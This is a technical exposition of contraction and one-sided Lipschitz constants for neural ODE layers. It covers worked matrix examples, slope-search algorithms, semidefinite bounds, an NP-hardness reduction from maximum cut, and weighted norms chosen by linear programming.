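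### When the constant is exact

The worst-case constant covers every slope matrix in the box. It equals the one-sided Lipschitz constant if the layer's slopes can get arbitrarily close to the worst ones. In the Hopfield model they always can, because the slope of neuron $i$ depends only on $x_i$ and the coordinates of $x$ vary freely.

In the firing-rate model, the slopes depend on $Ax + b$. If $A$ is invertible, this vector takes every value as $x$ varies, so we can choose which ReLU neurons have positive inputs and which have negative ones. For tanh, we can set chosen inputs to 0, where the slope is 1, and make the others large in magnitude, where the slope approaches 0. Davydov and colleagues conclude that both the $\ell_1$ and the $\ell_\infty$ formulas are exact for invertible $A$, and state them only as upper bounds otherwise.

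The $\ell_\infty$ formula is exact for every weight matrix, invertible or not. The proof of the lemma only requires the slope in the row that attains the maximum to be at one end of its range, regardless of the slopes in the other rows. If row $i$ of $A$ is nonzero, the input to neuron $i$ takes every real value, so the neuron's slope comes arbitrarily close to both ends. A zero row contributes $-c_i$ whatever its slope.

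The $\ell_1$ formula is exact only if a particular combination of slopes can occur, and it may not occur when the matrix is singular. Take the matrix with all four entries equal to $-1$, no bias and no leak. Both neurons receive the same input, $-x_1 - x_2$, so they always have the same slope. The formula's value of 1 requires one neuron to be off while the other is on, so the true $\ell_1$ constant is smaller, namely 0. For a singular matrix, the constant can also depend on the bias. With ReLU and two different biases, this example has a strip of states where only one neuron is on, and the constant is 1.

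### Tanh, ReLU and the cost of the computation

The formulas depend only on the ends of the slope interval, which are the same for tanh and ReLU. A tanh layer and a ReLU layer with the same invertible weight matrix therefore have the same global constant, whatever their biases. Their constants can differ on a limited region, where the tanh layer may stay away from saturation.

The logistic sigmoid also belongs to this class, but its slope never exceeds $1/4$. With the slope interval $[0, 1/4]$ and a unit leak, the constant is $-1 + \max(0, \mu_\infty(A)/4)$. The model then contracts for $\mu_\infty(A) < 4$, whereas the general interval $[0, 1]$ would require $\mu_\infty(A) < 1$.

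Computing either constant takes one pass over the entries of $A$, adding absolute values by row or by column and treating the diagonal separately. For a layer with 784 neurons, $A$ has about 615,000 entries. The number of operations grows as $n^2$, which Kuang and Lin note is the same order as evaluating the network once.

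## The Euclidean constant for one layer

In the Euclidean norm, the logarithmic norm of a matrix is the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part. The worst-case constant of the layer $\sigma(Ax + b)$ is therefore

$$c_2 = \max_D\ \lambda_{\max}\Big(\frac{DA + A^\top D}{2}\Big),$$

with every slope in $D$ between $m$ and 1. Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*, treat this as an optimization problem over the slopes. In $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, one pass over the entries of $A$ gives the constant. In $\ell_2$ there is no such shortcut, so one searches for bad slopes to bound $c_2$ from below and uses matrix inequalities to bound it from above.

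Guglielmi and colleagues point out that requiring only that the eigenvalues of $DA$ have negative real parts for every $D$, though simpler, does not guarantee stability. The slopes change along a trajectory, and a linear system whose matrix changes with time can be unstable even if every solution would decay with the matrix fixed at any one of its values.

### Why two corners are not enough

The two-corner lemma of Davydov and colleagues works because row $i$ of $DA$ contains only the slope $d_i$. The symmetric part does not have this property. Its off-diagonal entries are

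$$\tfrac12\,(d_i a_{ij} + d_j a_{ji}),$$

so each one mixes two slopes, and the eigenvalue depends on all of them together. For the example matrix $R$ with rows $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$ and slopes in $[0, 1]$, the four corners are:

| Slopes $(d_1, d_2)$ | Rows of the symmetric part of $DR$ | $\mu_2(DR)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | $(-2, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -3)$ | −0.919 |
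| $(1, 0)$ | $(-2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0)$ | 0.118 |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$ | 0.303 |

The worst case is 0.303, with the first neuron off and the second on, while the two uniform corners alone would give a constant of 0. In this case, the separation that grows fastest points along $(1, 0.303)$. Its first coordinate does not change because the first neuron is off, while the second neuron increases its second coordinate. Since $R$ is invertible, this combination of slopes occurs, at least in the limit, so 0.303 is the exact one-sided Lipschitz constant of both the tanh and the ReLU layer. At $T = 1$ it allows distances to grow by a factor of 1.35. Grönwall's bound allows a factor of 62, and the $\ell_\infty$ constant of 0 allows no growth in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

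The gap between uniform and mixed corners can be far larger. Guglielmi and colleagues consider matrices with rows $(a_{11}, k)$ and $(-k, a_{22})$, where both diagonal entries are negative. The entries $k$ and $-k$ cancel in the symmetric part, so $\mu_2(A)$ does not depend on $k$. With $-1$ on the diagonal and $k = 10$, $\mu_2(A) = -1$. Switching off either neuron removes the cancellation and raises the value to 4.52. The Euclidean constant for this matrix is still smaller than the constants in $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$, which are 9 and 10.

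### Switching on one neuron

Suppose slopes can fall to 0, and switch on neuron $i$ alone. Then $DA$ has a single nonzero row, the row $r_i$ of $A$, and for a unit vector $x$

$$x^\top DAx = x_i\,(r_i^\top x).$$

This product is largest when $x$ points halfway between the $i$-th coordinate axis and $r_i$. Its value there gives a lower bound for every neuron:

$$c_2 \ge \frac{a_{ii} + \|r_i\|_2}{2}.$$

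The length of a row is at least $|a_{ii}|$, and greater if any other entry is nonzero. So the bound is positive unless the row's off-diagonal entries are all zero and $a_{ii} \le 0$. This means $c_2$ is positive whenever one neuron takes input from another, however strongly the neurons inhibit themselves. For a tanh or ReLU layer without a leak, the plain Euclidean norm is therefore nearly useless for showing that distances do not grow.

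A leak can offset this. If every coordinate decays at the same rate $\gamma$, the constant becomes $c_2 - \gamma$. With a unit leak, the layer built from $R$ contracts at rate 0.697 in $\ell_2$, compared with 1 in $\ell_\infty$. By the lower bound, the worst-case constant cannot show contraction if $a_{ii} + \|r_i\|_2 \ge 2\gamma$ for at least one neuron $i$.

An equally simple upper bound has the same shape. Any slope in $[0, 1]$ differs from $\tfrac12$ by at most $\tfrac12$, so $D = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 E$ with $\|E\|_2 \le 1$, and subadditivity gives

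$$c_2 \le \frac{\mu_2(A) + \|A\|_2}{2}.$$

For $R$ this is 1.61, more than five times too large. For the matrix with $k = 10$ it is exact.

For the Hopfield form $A\sigma(x)$, columns replace rows, because a matrix and its transpose have the same $\mu_2$. The Hopfield layer built from $R$ has the constant 0.414, which comes from the first column.

### Searching for the worst slopes

Checking every corner is infeasible for larger layers. A layer with 64 neurons has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ corners, each with its own eigenvalue problem, so Guglielmi and colleagues use a search instead.

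Let $x$ be the direction of a small separation, scaled to length 1, and let $z = Ax$ be the resulting change in the neurons' inputs. Then

$$x^\top DAx = \sum_i d_i\,x_i z_i.$$

If $x_i z_i$ is positive, neuron $i$ pushes the two trajectories apart in coordinate $i$, and the worst slope is the steepest one. If it is negative, the neuron pulls them together, and the worst slope is the flattest one. These signs determine the worst slopes for a fixed direction, but the problem is still difficult because the worst direction depends on the slopes.

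The gradient system handles this by changing the slopes gradually. At each moment, $x$ is the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the symmetric part of $DA$. If that eigenvalue is simple, it changes at the rate $\sum_i \dot d_i\,x_i z_i$, where the dot means the derivative in an artificial search time. The direction of steepest ascent is

$$\dot d_i = x_i z_i.$$

A slope that reaches $m$ or 1 stays there as long as the formula would move it outside $[m, 1]$. The algorithm takes Euler steps and shortens any step that does not increase $\lambda$.

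At a local maximum, $x_i z_i = 0$ must hold for any slope strictly between $m$ and 1, since otherwise raising or lowering that slope slightly would increase $\lambda$. For a typical matrix, $x_i z_i$ is nonzero for every $i$, so every slope is either $m$ or 1 and the search ends at a corner.

De Marinis and colleagues use a faster update that changes the slopes in jumps instead of gradually. They compute $x$, set each slope to 1 or $m$ according to the sign of $x_i z_i$, and repeat until nothing changes. If 20 rounds are not enough, they switch to the gradient system. The value never decreases, because changing the slopes with $x$ fixed gives at least as large a value, and so does then updating $x$ for the new slopes. Each round requires computing one eigenvector. Their full correction of a weight matrix, which repeats this search many times, takes a few seconds for 64 neurons and several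 minutes for 1,000.

### Local optima

Give the layer built from $R$ a leaky ReLU with lowest slope 0.1. Starting from slopes of 1, the gradient system ends at $(0.1, 1)$. The worst direction there is $(3, 1)$, which changes the inputs by $R(3, 1) = (-5, 3)$. The products are $-15$ and 3, and dividing by the squared length 10 gives

$$\lambda = \frac{0.1 \cdot (-15) + 1 \cdot 3}{10} = 0.15.$$

This is the global maximum, but it is not the only local one. The corner $(0.1, 0.1)$ has the value $-0.092$ and the corner $(1, 0.1)$ has $-0.110$, and at both of them any small permitted change of the slopes lowers the value. The sign update, also started from slopes of 1, finds both products negative, sets both slopes to 0.1 and stops. Taken at face value, its answer of $-0.092$ would prove that the layer contracts, when in fact some separations grow at rate 0.15. (De Marinis and colleagues start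 each update from the slopes found for a slightly different matrix, which helps but guarantees nothing.)

Guglielmi and colleagues give an example with three neurons and $m = 0.2$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 & 1.5 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 \\ -1 & -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It has local maxima of 1.143, 0.876 and 0.824. Stopping at the lowest would give a growth factor of 2.28 at $T = 1$ instead of 3.14. De Marinis and colleagues followed a weight matrix as it changed gradually and found an interval in which two different corners were both local maxima. Their algorithm stayed at the old corner until that corner was no longer a local maximum.

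A search bounds $c_2$ only from below. A positive result shows that contraction fails for at least one slope matrix in the box, but a negative result does not prove that contraction holds for all of them. Restarting from many different slopes makes an error less likely but does not rule it out.

### The critical slope

If $\mu_2(A)$ is negative, the layer contracts when all slopes are close to 1. Guglielmi and colleagues look for the critical slope $m^\star$, the smallest lower bound $m$ on the slopes for which $c_2 \le 0$. Raising $m$ shrinks the set of possible slopes, so $c_2$ cannot increase, and a one-dimensional search is enough to find $m^\star$.

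For $R$ one can solve the problem by hand. At the corner $(m, 1)$ the symmetric part has rows $(-2m, 1 + m/2)$ and $(1 + m/2, -3)$. Its largest eigenvalue is 0 when the determinant vanishes:

$$6m = \Big(1 + \frac m2\Big)^2, \qquad m^2 - 20m + 4 = 0, \qquad m^\star = 10 - 4\sqrt6 \approx 0.202.$$

Guglielmi and colleagues report the same number but attribute it to the corner $(1, m)$. The value at that corner already reaches 0 at $m \approx 0.051$, so that corner does not determine the number. The leaky ReLU's slope of 0.1 is below the critical slope, although in $\ell_\infty$ any positive minimum slope is enough for $R$.

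For larger matrices they use Newton's method. As $m$ rises, only the slopes that sit at $m$ move, so the derivative of $\lambda$ with respect to $m$ is the sum of $x_i z_i$ over those neurons. The search for the worst slopes has already computed these products, and the next estimate is

$$m - \frac{\lambda}{\sum_{d_i = m} x_i z_i}.$$

For $R$, starting from $m = 0.1$, we have $\lambda = 0.15$ and a sum of $-1.5$, so the first step gives 0.2. The next step gives 0.20204, correct to five decimals. In the experiments of Guglielmi and colleagues, about five steps were enough on average. If Newton's method fails to converge, they switch to bisection.

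Another of their examples is the matrix $A$ with rows $(-2, 1, 2)$, $(-1, -3, 1)$ and $(0, 4, -3)$, for which $\mu_2(A) \approx -0.206$. Newton's method for the smallest allowed slope starts at 0.9, moves to 0.7979 and converges to 0.8023. The worst corner has the second slope at this minimum and the other two at 1. Every neuron's slope must therefore stay above about 80% of its maximum, which excludes tanh, ReLU and the usual leaky versions of ReLU.

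A negative $\mu_2(A)$ on its own says little about $m^\star$. For the matrices with entries $k$ and $-k$, the critical slope approaches 1 as $k$ grows, while $\mu_2(A)$ stays the same. Including the ordinary norm gives a guarantee, which Guglielmi and colleagues prove:

$$m^\star \le 1 - \frac{|\mu_2(A)|}{\|A\|_2}.$$

For $R$ the right-hand side is 0.778, far above 0.202. A better estimate uses the constant $c_0$ for slopes in $[0, 1]$. Every slope matrix with entries in $[m, 1]$ equals $mI + (1 - m)D'$ for some $D'$ with entries in $[0, 1]$, so subadditivity bounds the constant by $m\mu_2(A) + (1 - m)c_0$. This bound is at most zero when $m \ge c_0/(c_0 + |\mu_2(A)|)$, and for $R$ the threshold is 0.248. The same argument works with an upper bound on $c_0$ in place of $c_0$.

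When the weights change with time, one can fix $m$ and integrate the worst-case rate. Guglielmi and colleagues do this for three neurons whose weights change at a constant rate. At $t = 0$ the weight matrix is

$$A(0) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0.5 \\ -1 & -3 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and by $T = 2$ it has become the matrix above with three local maxima.

| Lowest slope $m$ | Integral of the rate | Growth factor $C$ |
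|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.247 | 3.48 |
| 0.05 | 1.117 | 3.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 2.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.661 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | −0.141 | 0.868 |

They describe the case $m = 0.5$ as strictly contractive, but this is true only over the whole interval. The worst-case rate is at least 0.18 at $t = 0$ and at least 0.54 at $t = 2$, so distances may grow at first and again near the end, with enough decay in between to offset this growth. The figures are also estimates, because they come from the trapezoidal rule without an error bound and from a local search, which can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. The bound may also be loose, since it is sharp only if some trajectory passes through the worst slopes at every moment, and there may be no such trajectory.

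### Upper bounds from matrix inequalities

To certify a constant, one needs an argument that covers all slopes at once. Control theory offers a standard one, which replaces each slope condition by a quadratic inequality. Let $w$ be the separation of two states, $z = Aw$ the difference in the neurons' inputs and $v$ the difference in their outputs. A slope between 0 and 1 means that $v_i$ lies between 0 and $z_i$, which is the same as

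$$v_i\,(z_i - v_i) \ge 0.$$

The goal is to show that $w^\top v \le c\,\|w\|_2^2$ whenever all these inequalities hold. Choose a positive number $q_i$ for each neuron, called a multiplier, and suppose that

$$c\,\|w\|_2^2 - w^\top v \ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\,v_i\,(z_i - v_i)$$

for all vectors $w$ and $v$, including pairs that no activation could produce. For the pairs that do occur, the right-hand side is not negative, and the goal follows. This step is the S-lemma. With a single quadratic constraint the method loses nothing, but with one constraint per neuron it may give a value of $c$ that is too large.

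With $Q$ as the diagonal matrix of multipliers, the condition says that the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2cI & -(I + A^\top Q) \\ -(I + QA) & 2Q \end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalue. The unknowns $c$ and $Q$ enter linearly, which makes this a linear matrix inequality, and semidefinite programming finds the smallest $c$. One can also eliminate $v$ by inserting its worst value, $v_i = (w_i + q_i z_i)/(2q_i)$. That leaves an explicit bound:

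$$c_2 \le \tfrac14\,\lambda_{\max}\big(Q^{-1} + A + A^\top + A^\top QA\big).$$

The inequality holds for every choice of positive multipliers, so a poor choice makes the bound loose but still valid. For $R$, the multipliers 0.589 and 0.277 give a bound of 0.303, which matches the worst corner found by the search, so the constant is 0.303.

If the search ends at a local maximum where no $x_i$ or $z_i$ is zero, we can take $q_i = |x_i/z_i|$ as the multipliers. The value $\lambda$ found by the search is then an eigenvalue of the matrix in the bound, including the factor $\tfrac14$. If it is the largest eigenvalue, the upper and lower bounds coincide and the local maximum is global. Checking this takes one more eigenvalue computation. If $\lambda$ is not the largest, semidefinite programming may still find multipliers that prove the maximum is global.

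For slopes in $[m, 1]$, splitting $D$ into $mI + (1 - m)D'$ gives

$$c_2 \le \tfrac14\,\lambda_{\max}\big((1 + m)(A + A^\top) + (1 - m)(Q^{-1} + A^\top QA)\big).$$

For the leaky ReLU, the direction $(3, 1)$ and the inputs $(-5, 3)$ suggest the multipliers $3/5$ and $1/3$ for $R$. With these multipliers, the bound is exactly 0.15, so the gradient search found the true worst case.

For $R$, separate multipliers for each neuron give 0.303, while the best common multiplier gives 0.416. In *Contracting Dynamics for Biologically Plausible Neural Networks and Optimization*, Centorrino (2024) applies a version with one common multiplier to networks with arbitrary weights and unequal leaks, and calls the results conservative.

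Once $Q$ is known, checking the bound takes one eigenvalue computation, which is on the order of $n^3$ operations at most. Finding the best $Q$ takes more computation, roughly $n^4$ operations per iteration of a general-purpose solver, which is practical for 64 neurons but slow for 1,000.

In *Contracting Neural Networks*, Gokhale and colleagues use separate multipliers and also let the norm vary. They replace the Euclidean length by $\sqrt{w^\top Pw}$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. For the firing-rate model with a unit leak, contraction at rate $c$ follows if

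$$\begin{pmatrix} -2(1 - c)P & P + A^\top Q \\ P + QA & -2Q \end{pmatrix}$$

has no positive eigenvalue. The unknown $P$ has about $n^2/2$ entries, which raises the cost to roughly $n^6$ operations per iteration. The paper calls its conditions sharp, but the word needs some care. For general weights, the proof shows only that the inequality is sufficient for contraction. The conditions admit the largest set of weight matrices known so far, and they give the best possible rate when the weight matrix is symmetric.

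### Symmetric weights

If $A$ is symmetric, neurons $i$ and $j$ influence each other equally, and the problem has a complete answer. Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues (2023), in *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights*, showed that for slopes in $[0, 1]$ and a suitable $P$, the worst-case constant without a leak is

$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha(A)\big),$$

where $\alpha(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. (If $\alpha(A)$ is exactly 0, they get arbitrarily close to 0.) No norm can do better, because the Jacobian is $A$ when all slopes are 1 and zero when all slopes are 0. With a unit leak, the firing-rate model therefore contracts if $\alpha(A) < 1$.

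When all eigenvalues of $A$ are negative, the proof takes one line. Choose $P = -A$. The growth of the squared length is then governed by

$$w^\top PDAw = -(Aw)^\top D(Aw) \le 0.$$

When $\alpha = \alpha(A)$ is positive, choose $P$ so that its square root has the same eigenvectors as $A$, with the eigenvalue $2\alpha\big(1 + \sqrt{1 - \lambda/\alpha}\big)$ for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$. This makes $A = P^{1/2} - P/(4\alpha)$. Giving every neuron the multiplier $4\alpha$ then yields

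$$w^\top PDAw \le \frac{\|Pw + 4\alpha Aw\|_2^2}{16\alpha} = \frac{\|4\alpha P^{1/2}w\|_2^2}{16\alpha} = \alpha\,w^\top Pw.$$

One common multiplier is thus enough for symmetric weights if $P$ is chosen correctly. In the thesis, Centorrino tested the inequality with $P = (-A)^{1/2}$, found it failed, and took this as a sign that the condition was too strict. Gokhale and colleagues later showed that the inequality holds with $P = -A$.

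The symmetric result can allow much stronger weights than the $\ell_\infty$ condition. In a network of ten neurons that inhibit one another with strength $g$, every off-diagonal weight is $-g$, the diagonal is zero, and the eigenvalues are $g$ and $-9g$. With a unit leak, the symmetric result guarantees contraction for $g < 1$, while the $\ell_\infty$ condition $\mu_\infty(A) < 1$ requires $g < 1/9$. However, converting the result back to ordinary Euclidean distance multiplies the bound by $1 + \sqrt{10} \approx 4.2$ in this example.

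### How hard the exact problem is

The published hardness results concern a related problem, computing the ordinary Lipschitz constant of a network that maps inputs directly to outputs. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to the other $\ell_p$ norms. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) shows that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible method for two-layer networks whose output is a convex function of the input, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP.

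None of these theorems covers $\max_D \mu_2(DA)$, which involves a single matrix $A$ and a logarithmic norm. But computing this maximum is also NP-hard, by a reduction from maximum cut, the classical NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

Take a graph with $n$ vertices and let $K$ be its Laplacian, the matrix with the number of neighbours of each vertex on the diagonal and $-1$ for each edge. Build a layer with one neuron per vertex and one extra neuron in front:

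$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \ell & -\mathbf 1^\top \\ 2 \cdot \mathbf 1 & K \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \ell = 100n^3,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the column of $n$ ones. The entry $\ell$ is so large that the worst case has the extra neuron on. Let $d$ be the vector of the other slopes, each 0 or 1, and let $S$ be the symmetric part of the block that $K$ contributes. The symmetric part of the whole Jacobian then has $\ell$ in its corner, $S$ in the lower block and the vector $b = d - \tfrac12\mathbf 1$ between them. Its largest eigenvalue satisfies

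$$\lambda = \ell + \frac{b^\top b}{\lambda} + \frac{b^\top Sb}{\lambda^2} + \cdots$$

Every entry of $b$ is $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, so $b^\top b = n/4$ at every corner. Since $K\mathbf 1 = 0$, the next term simplifies to $b^\top Sb = \tfrac12 d^\top Kd$, which is half the number of edges between neurons that are on and neurons that are off. The remaining terms are too small to outweigh a difference of one edge. The worst slopes therefore give a maximum cut, so an efficient method for computing $c_2$ would solve maximum cut efficiently.

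The same construction shows that deciding whether a layer with a given leak has a negative worst-case constant in the plain Euclidean norm is NP-hard. Semidefinite programming computes its bound on $c_2$ to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, that bound must exceed $c_2$ for some weight matrices, even with the best multipliers.

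## Choosing the weights of the norm

Changing the units of the coordinates leaves a system as it was but alters every distance in it. If $y = Qx$ for an invertible matrix $Q$, then $y$ follows $dy/dt = Qf(Q^{-1}y)$, and its Jacobian is $QJQ^{-1}$. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as $J$ but usually a different logarithmic norm. Applying an ordinary norm to $y$ amounts to applying the weighted norm $\|Qx\|$ to $x$, so the logarithmic norm that belongs to the weighted norm is

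$$\mu_Q(A) = \mu(QAQ^{-1}).$$

As Aminzare and Sontag stress, contraction is therefore a property of a system together with a norm, and choosing the norm is a key step in the analysis. In the simplest case $Q$ is diagonal, and each coordinate gets a positive weight $\eta_i$:

| Weighted norm of $x$ | Logarithmic norm of $A$ |
|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$: largest $\lvert x_i \rvert/\eta_i$ | largest $a_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i}\lvert a_{ij} \rvert$ over the rows $i$ |
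| $\ell_1$: sum of $\eta_i\lvert x_i \rvert$ | largest $a_{jj} + \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_j}\lvert a_{ij} \rvert$ over the columns $j$ |
| $\ell_2$: square root of the sum of $\eta_i x_i^2$ | smallest $b$ for which $HA + A^\top H - 2bH$ has no positive eigenvalue, where $H$ is the diagonal matrix of weights |

Weights rescale the off-diagonal entries and leave the diagonal entries unchanged. The example matrix $R$, with rows $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$, has $\mu_1(R) = 0$, so the unweighted $\ell_1$ norm does not show contraction. With the weights $(2, 1)$, the column values become $-2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = -1$ and $-3 + 2 \cdot 1 = -1$, so the weighted norm shows contraction at rate 1.

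### The best weights by linear programming

Let $\hat A$ be the Metzler majorant of $A$, the matrix with the same diagonal and with absolute values everywhere else. The weighted $\ell_\infty$ value of $A$ is at most $b$ exactly when

$$\sum_j \hat a_{ij}\,\eta_j \le b\,\eta_i \qquad \text{for every row } i.$$

For a fixed $b$, these are $n$ linear inequalities in the weights. They still hold when all weights are multiplied by the same positive number, so the solutions form a polyhedral cone. For $R$ and $b = -0.5$, the cone consists of all weights with $\eta_2/\eta_1$ between 0.8 and 1.5. At $b = -1$ it is the single ray $\eta_1 = \eta_2$, and for smaller $b$ it is empty.

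Davydov and colleagues minimise $b$ by bisection, because $b$ multiplies the unknown weights and a single linear program therefore cannot minimise it. The search starts with the interval from $-\|A\|$ to $\|A\|$. Each step fixes $b$ at the midpoint and solves a linear program for the weights. If suitable weights exist, the search continues in the lower half of the interval, otherwise in the upper half. Twenty steps shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. Linear programming solvers cannot handle the strict condition $\eta_i > 0$, but $\eta_i \ge 1$ can replace it because only the ratios of the weights matter. For $\ell_1$, the transpose of $\hat A$ replaces $\hat A$.

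The method extends to a whole layer with little extra computation. The two-corner lemma applies to each row separately, so it also holds with weights. For the firing-rate model $dx/dt = -Cx + \sigma(Ax + b_0)$ with bias $b_0$ and slopes in $[m, 1]$, the program needs $n$ inequalities for $-C + m\hat A$ and another $n$ for $-C + \hat A$, which together cover all $2^n$ corners of the slope box.

Weights also help in the less favourable norm, though not always enough to match the better one. Without a leak, the tanh or ReLU layer built from $R$ has the constant 2 in unweighted $\ell_1$. The best weights, in the ratio $\sqrt2$ to 1, lower it to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, still above the $\ell_\infty$ constant of 0.

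### The limit for a single matrix

For a single matrix no search is necessary. Suppose that every neuron can reach every other through a chain of nonzero connections. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the eigenvalue of $\hat A$ with the largest real part is then a real number, $\alpha(\hat A)$, with an eigenvector $v$ whose entries are all positive. Taking $\eta = v$ turns each row inequality into an equality with $b = \alpha(\hat A)$, so all rows have the same value. No other weights do better, because $A$ and $\hat A$ have the same weighted value and a logarithmic norm never lies below the spectral abscissa. Hence

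$$\inf_\eta \mu_{\infty,\eta}(A) = \alpha(\hat A) \ge \alpha(A).$$

If some neurons cannot reach others, we can add a small $\delta > 0$ to every entry of $\hat A$. The new matrix has a positive eigenvector, whose eigenvalue tends to $\alpha(\hat A)$ as $\delta$ falls to 0. The infimum over weights is still $\alpha(\hat A)$, but there may be no weights that attain it. In $\ell_1$ the weights are the left eigenvector $w$, which is $(2, 1)$ for $R$.

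If $A$ has no negative off-diagonal entries, then $\hat A = A$, and no other norm gives a smaller value than the best diagonal weights. For such matrices, these weights give $\alpha(A)$ in every $\ell_p$ norm, a more general result that Davydov and colleagues trace to work by Stoer and Witzgall in 1962. In $\ell_2$ the weights are $w_i/v_i$. For $R$ these are again 2 and 1, and they improve the Euclidean value from $-0.919$ to $-1$.

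The tie between norms can end when one set of weights has to serve many Jacobians. Aminzare and Sontag give the example of a molecule that binds to another and also decays. Its Jacobians have the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\delta - p & q \\ p & -q \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\delta > 0$ is the decay rate, $p$ ranges from 0 to some $p_{\max}$, and $q$ is positive and can be arbitrarily large. With $\ell_1$ weights $(1, s)$, the columns give $-\delta + p(s - 1)$ and $-q(1 - 1/s)$. Both stay negative for any $s$ between 1 and $1 + \delta/p_{\max}$. In $\ell_\infty$, the first row contains $q$ times a fixed positive factor, which eventually exceeds $\delta + p$. The same paper shows that no diagonal weights work in any $\ell_p$ norm with $p > 1$.

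Matrices with entries of both signs reveal what the majorant throws away. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A$ has eigenvalues $1 \pm i$, while $\hat A$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The $\ell_\infty$ logarithmic norm of $A$ is 2, and no diagonal weights lower it. The symmetric part of $A$ is the identity, so its Euclidean logarithmic norm is 1. This is the exact growth rate, since the flow rotates every separation while stretching it by $e^t$. At $t = 1$, the $\ell_\infty$ bound is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, while the true $\ell_\infty$ factor is 3.76. Converting the Euclidean bound to $\ell_\infty$ gives $\sqrt2\,e \approx 3.84$, so the Euclidean norm is the better choice here even for disturbances measured in $\ell_\infty$.

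### The price in the original norm

A certificate in a weighted norm has to be converted back if the threat or the output margin is in the original one. For $\ell_\infty$, with $k$ as the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest,

$$\|w(t)\|_\infty \le k\,e^{ct}\,\|w(0)\|_\infty.$$

The overshoot factor $k$ is the growth that the certificate allows before the exponential takes effect. Consider $dx/dt = Bx$ with

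$$B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unweighted $\ell_\infty$ gives the rate $-1 + 10 = 9$. With weights in the ratio 20 to 1, the first row gives $-1 + 10/20 = -0.5$ and the second $-1$, so the rate is $-0.5$ and the bound is $20e^{-0.5t}$. The flow itself multiplies separations in $\ell_\infty$ by at most $(1 + 10t)e^{-t}$.

| $\ell_\infty$ growth factor at $t = 5$ | Value |
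|---|---|
| bound without weights | about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ |
| bound with weights 20 to 1 | 1.64 |
| bound with weights 50 to 1 | 0.92 |
| true largest factor | 0.34 |

Some separations do grow at first, reaching up to about 4.07 times their initial length at $t = 0.9$. They are not all shorter than at the start until after $t \approx 3.6$, and the certificate with ratio 20 guarantees this only from $t \approx 6$.

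Here not every neuron can reach every other, and no weights attain the limiting rate of $-1$. A weight ratio of $k$ gives the rate $-1 + 10/k$, so the overshoot grows without bound as the rate approaches $-1$. A neural ODE stops at a fixed time $T$, so the quantity to minimise is $k\,e^{cT}$ rather than the rate $c$ alone. For $B$, the minimum is at $k = 10T$ when $T$ is at least 0.1, and the bound is then too large by a factor of less than $e \approx 2.72$. For larger matrices, one can add the constraints $1 \le \eta_i \le k$ to the linear program, find the best $c$ for several values of $k$ and keep the weights that give the smallest $k\,e^{cT}$.

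The factor $k$ also covers the worst combination of coordinates. The weighted bound limits each coordinate separately:

$$|w_i(t)| \le \eta_i\,e^{ct}\max_j \frac{|w_j(0)|}{\eta_j}.$$

With the weights 20 and 1, the factor of 20 applies only to the effect of the second input on the first output. For an output that depends only on the second coordinate, the bound is $e^{-0.5t}\|w(0)\|_\infty$, which allows no overshoot.

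A leak can remove the benefit of extreme norm weights. If $B$ is the weight matrix of a tanh layer with a unit leak, no certificate can give a contraction rate faster than 1. A norm-weight ratio of 10 already gives this rate, because the first row of $B$ then contributes $-1 + 10/10 = 0$.

### Diagonal weights in $\ell_2$

The Euclidean condition on the weights is also linear for fixed $b$, but it restricts the eigenvalues of a matrix, so each bisection step is a semidefinite program. This takes more computation than a linear program of similar size, but it allows off-diagonal entries of opposite sign to cancel. The matrix with rows $(-1, -1)$ and $(2, -1)$ has $\mu_2 = -0.5$, and weights in the ratio 2 to 1 lower this to $-1$, the matrix's spectral abscissa. In $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, the lowest logarithmic norm that diagonal weights can give is $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$.

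Davydov and colleagues arrange the resulting kinds of stability in a chain, from the most demanding to the least:

- $A$ is M-Hurwitz if $\alpha(\hat A) < 0$, so that some diagonal weights give a negative value in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$;
- it is Lyapunov diagonally stable if some diagonal weights give a negative value in $\ell_2$;
- it is totally Hurwitz if all eigenvalues have negative real parts, and this remains true after deleting any set of neurons;
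- it is Hurwitz if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts.

Each property implies the next, but none of these implications can be reversed. The matrix just discussed is diagonally stable but not M-Hurwitz. The matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(-4, -3)$ is Hurwitz, since both eigenvalues are $-1$, but deleting its second neuron leaves $dx/dt = x$, which is unstable.

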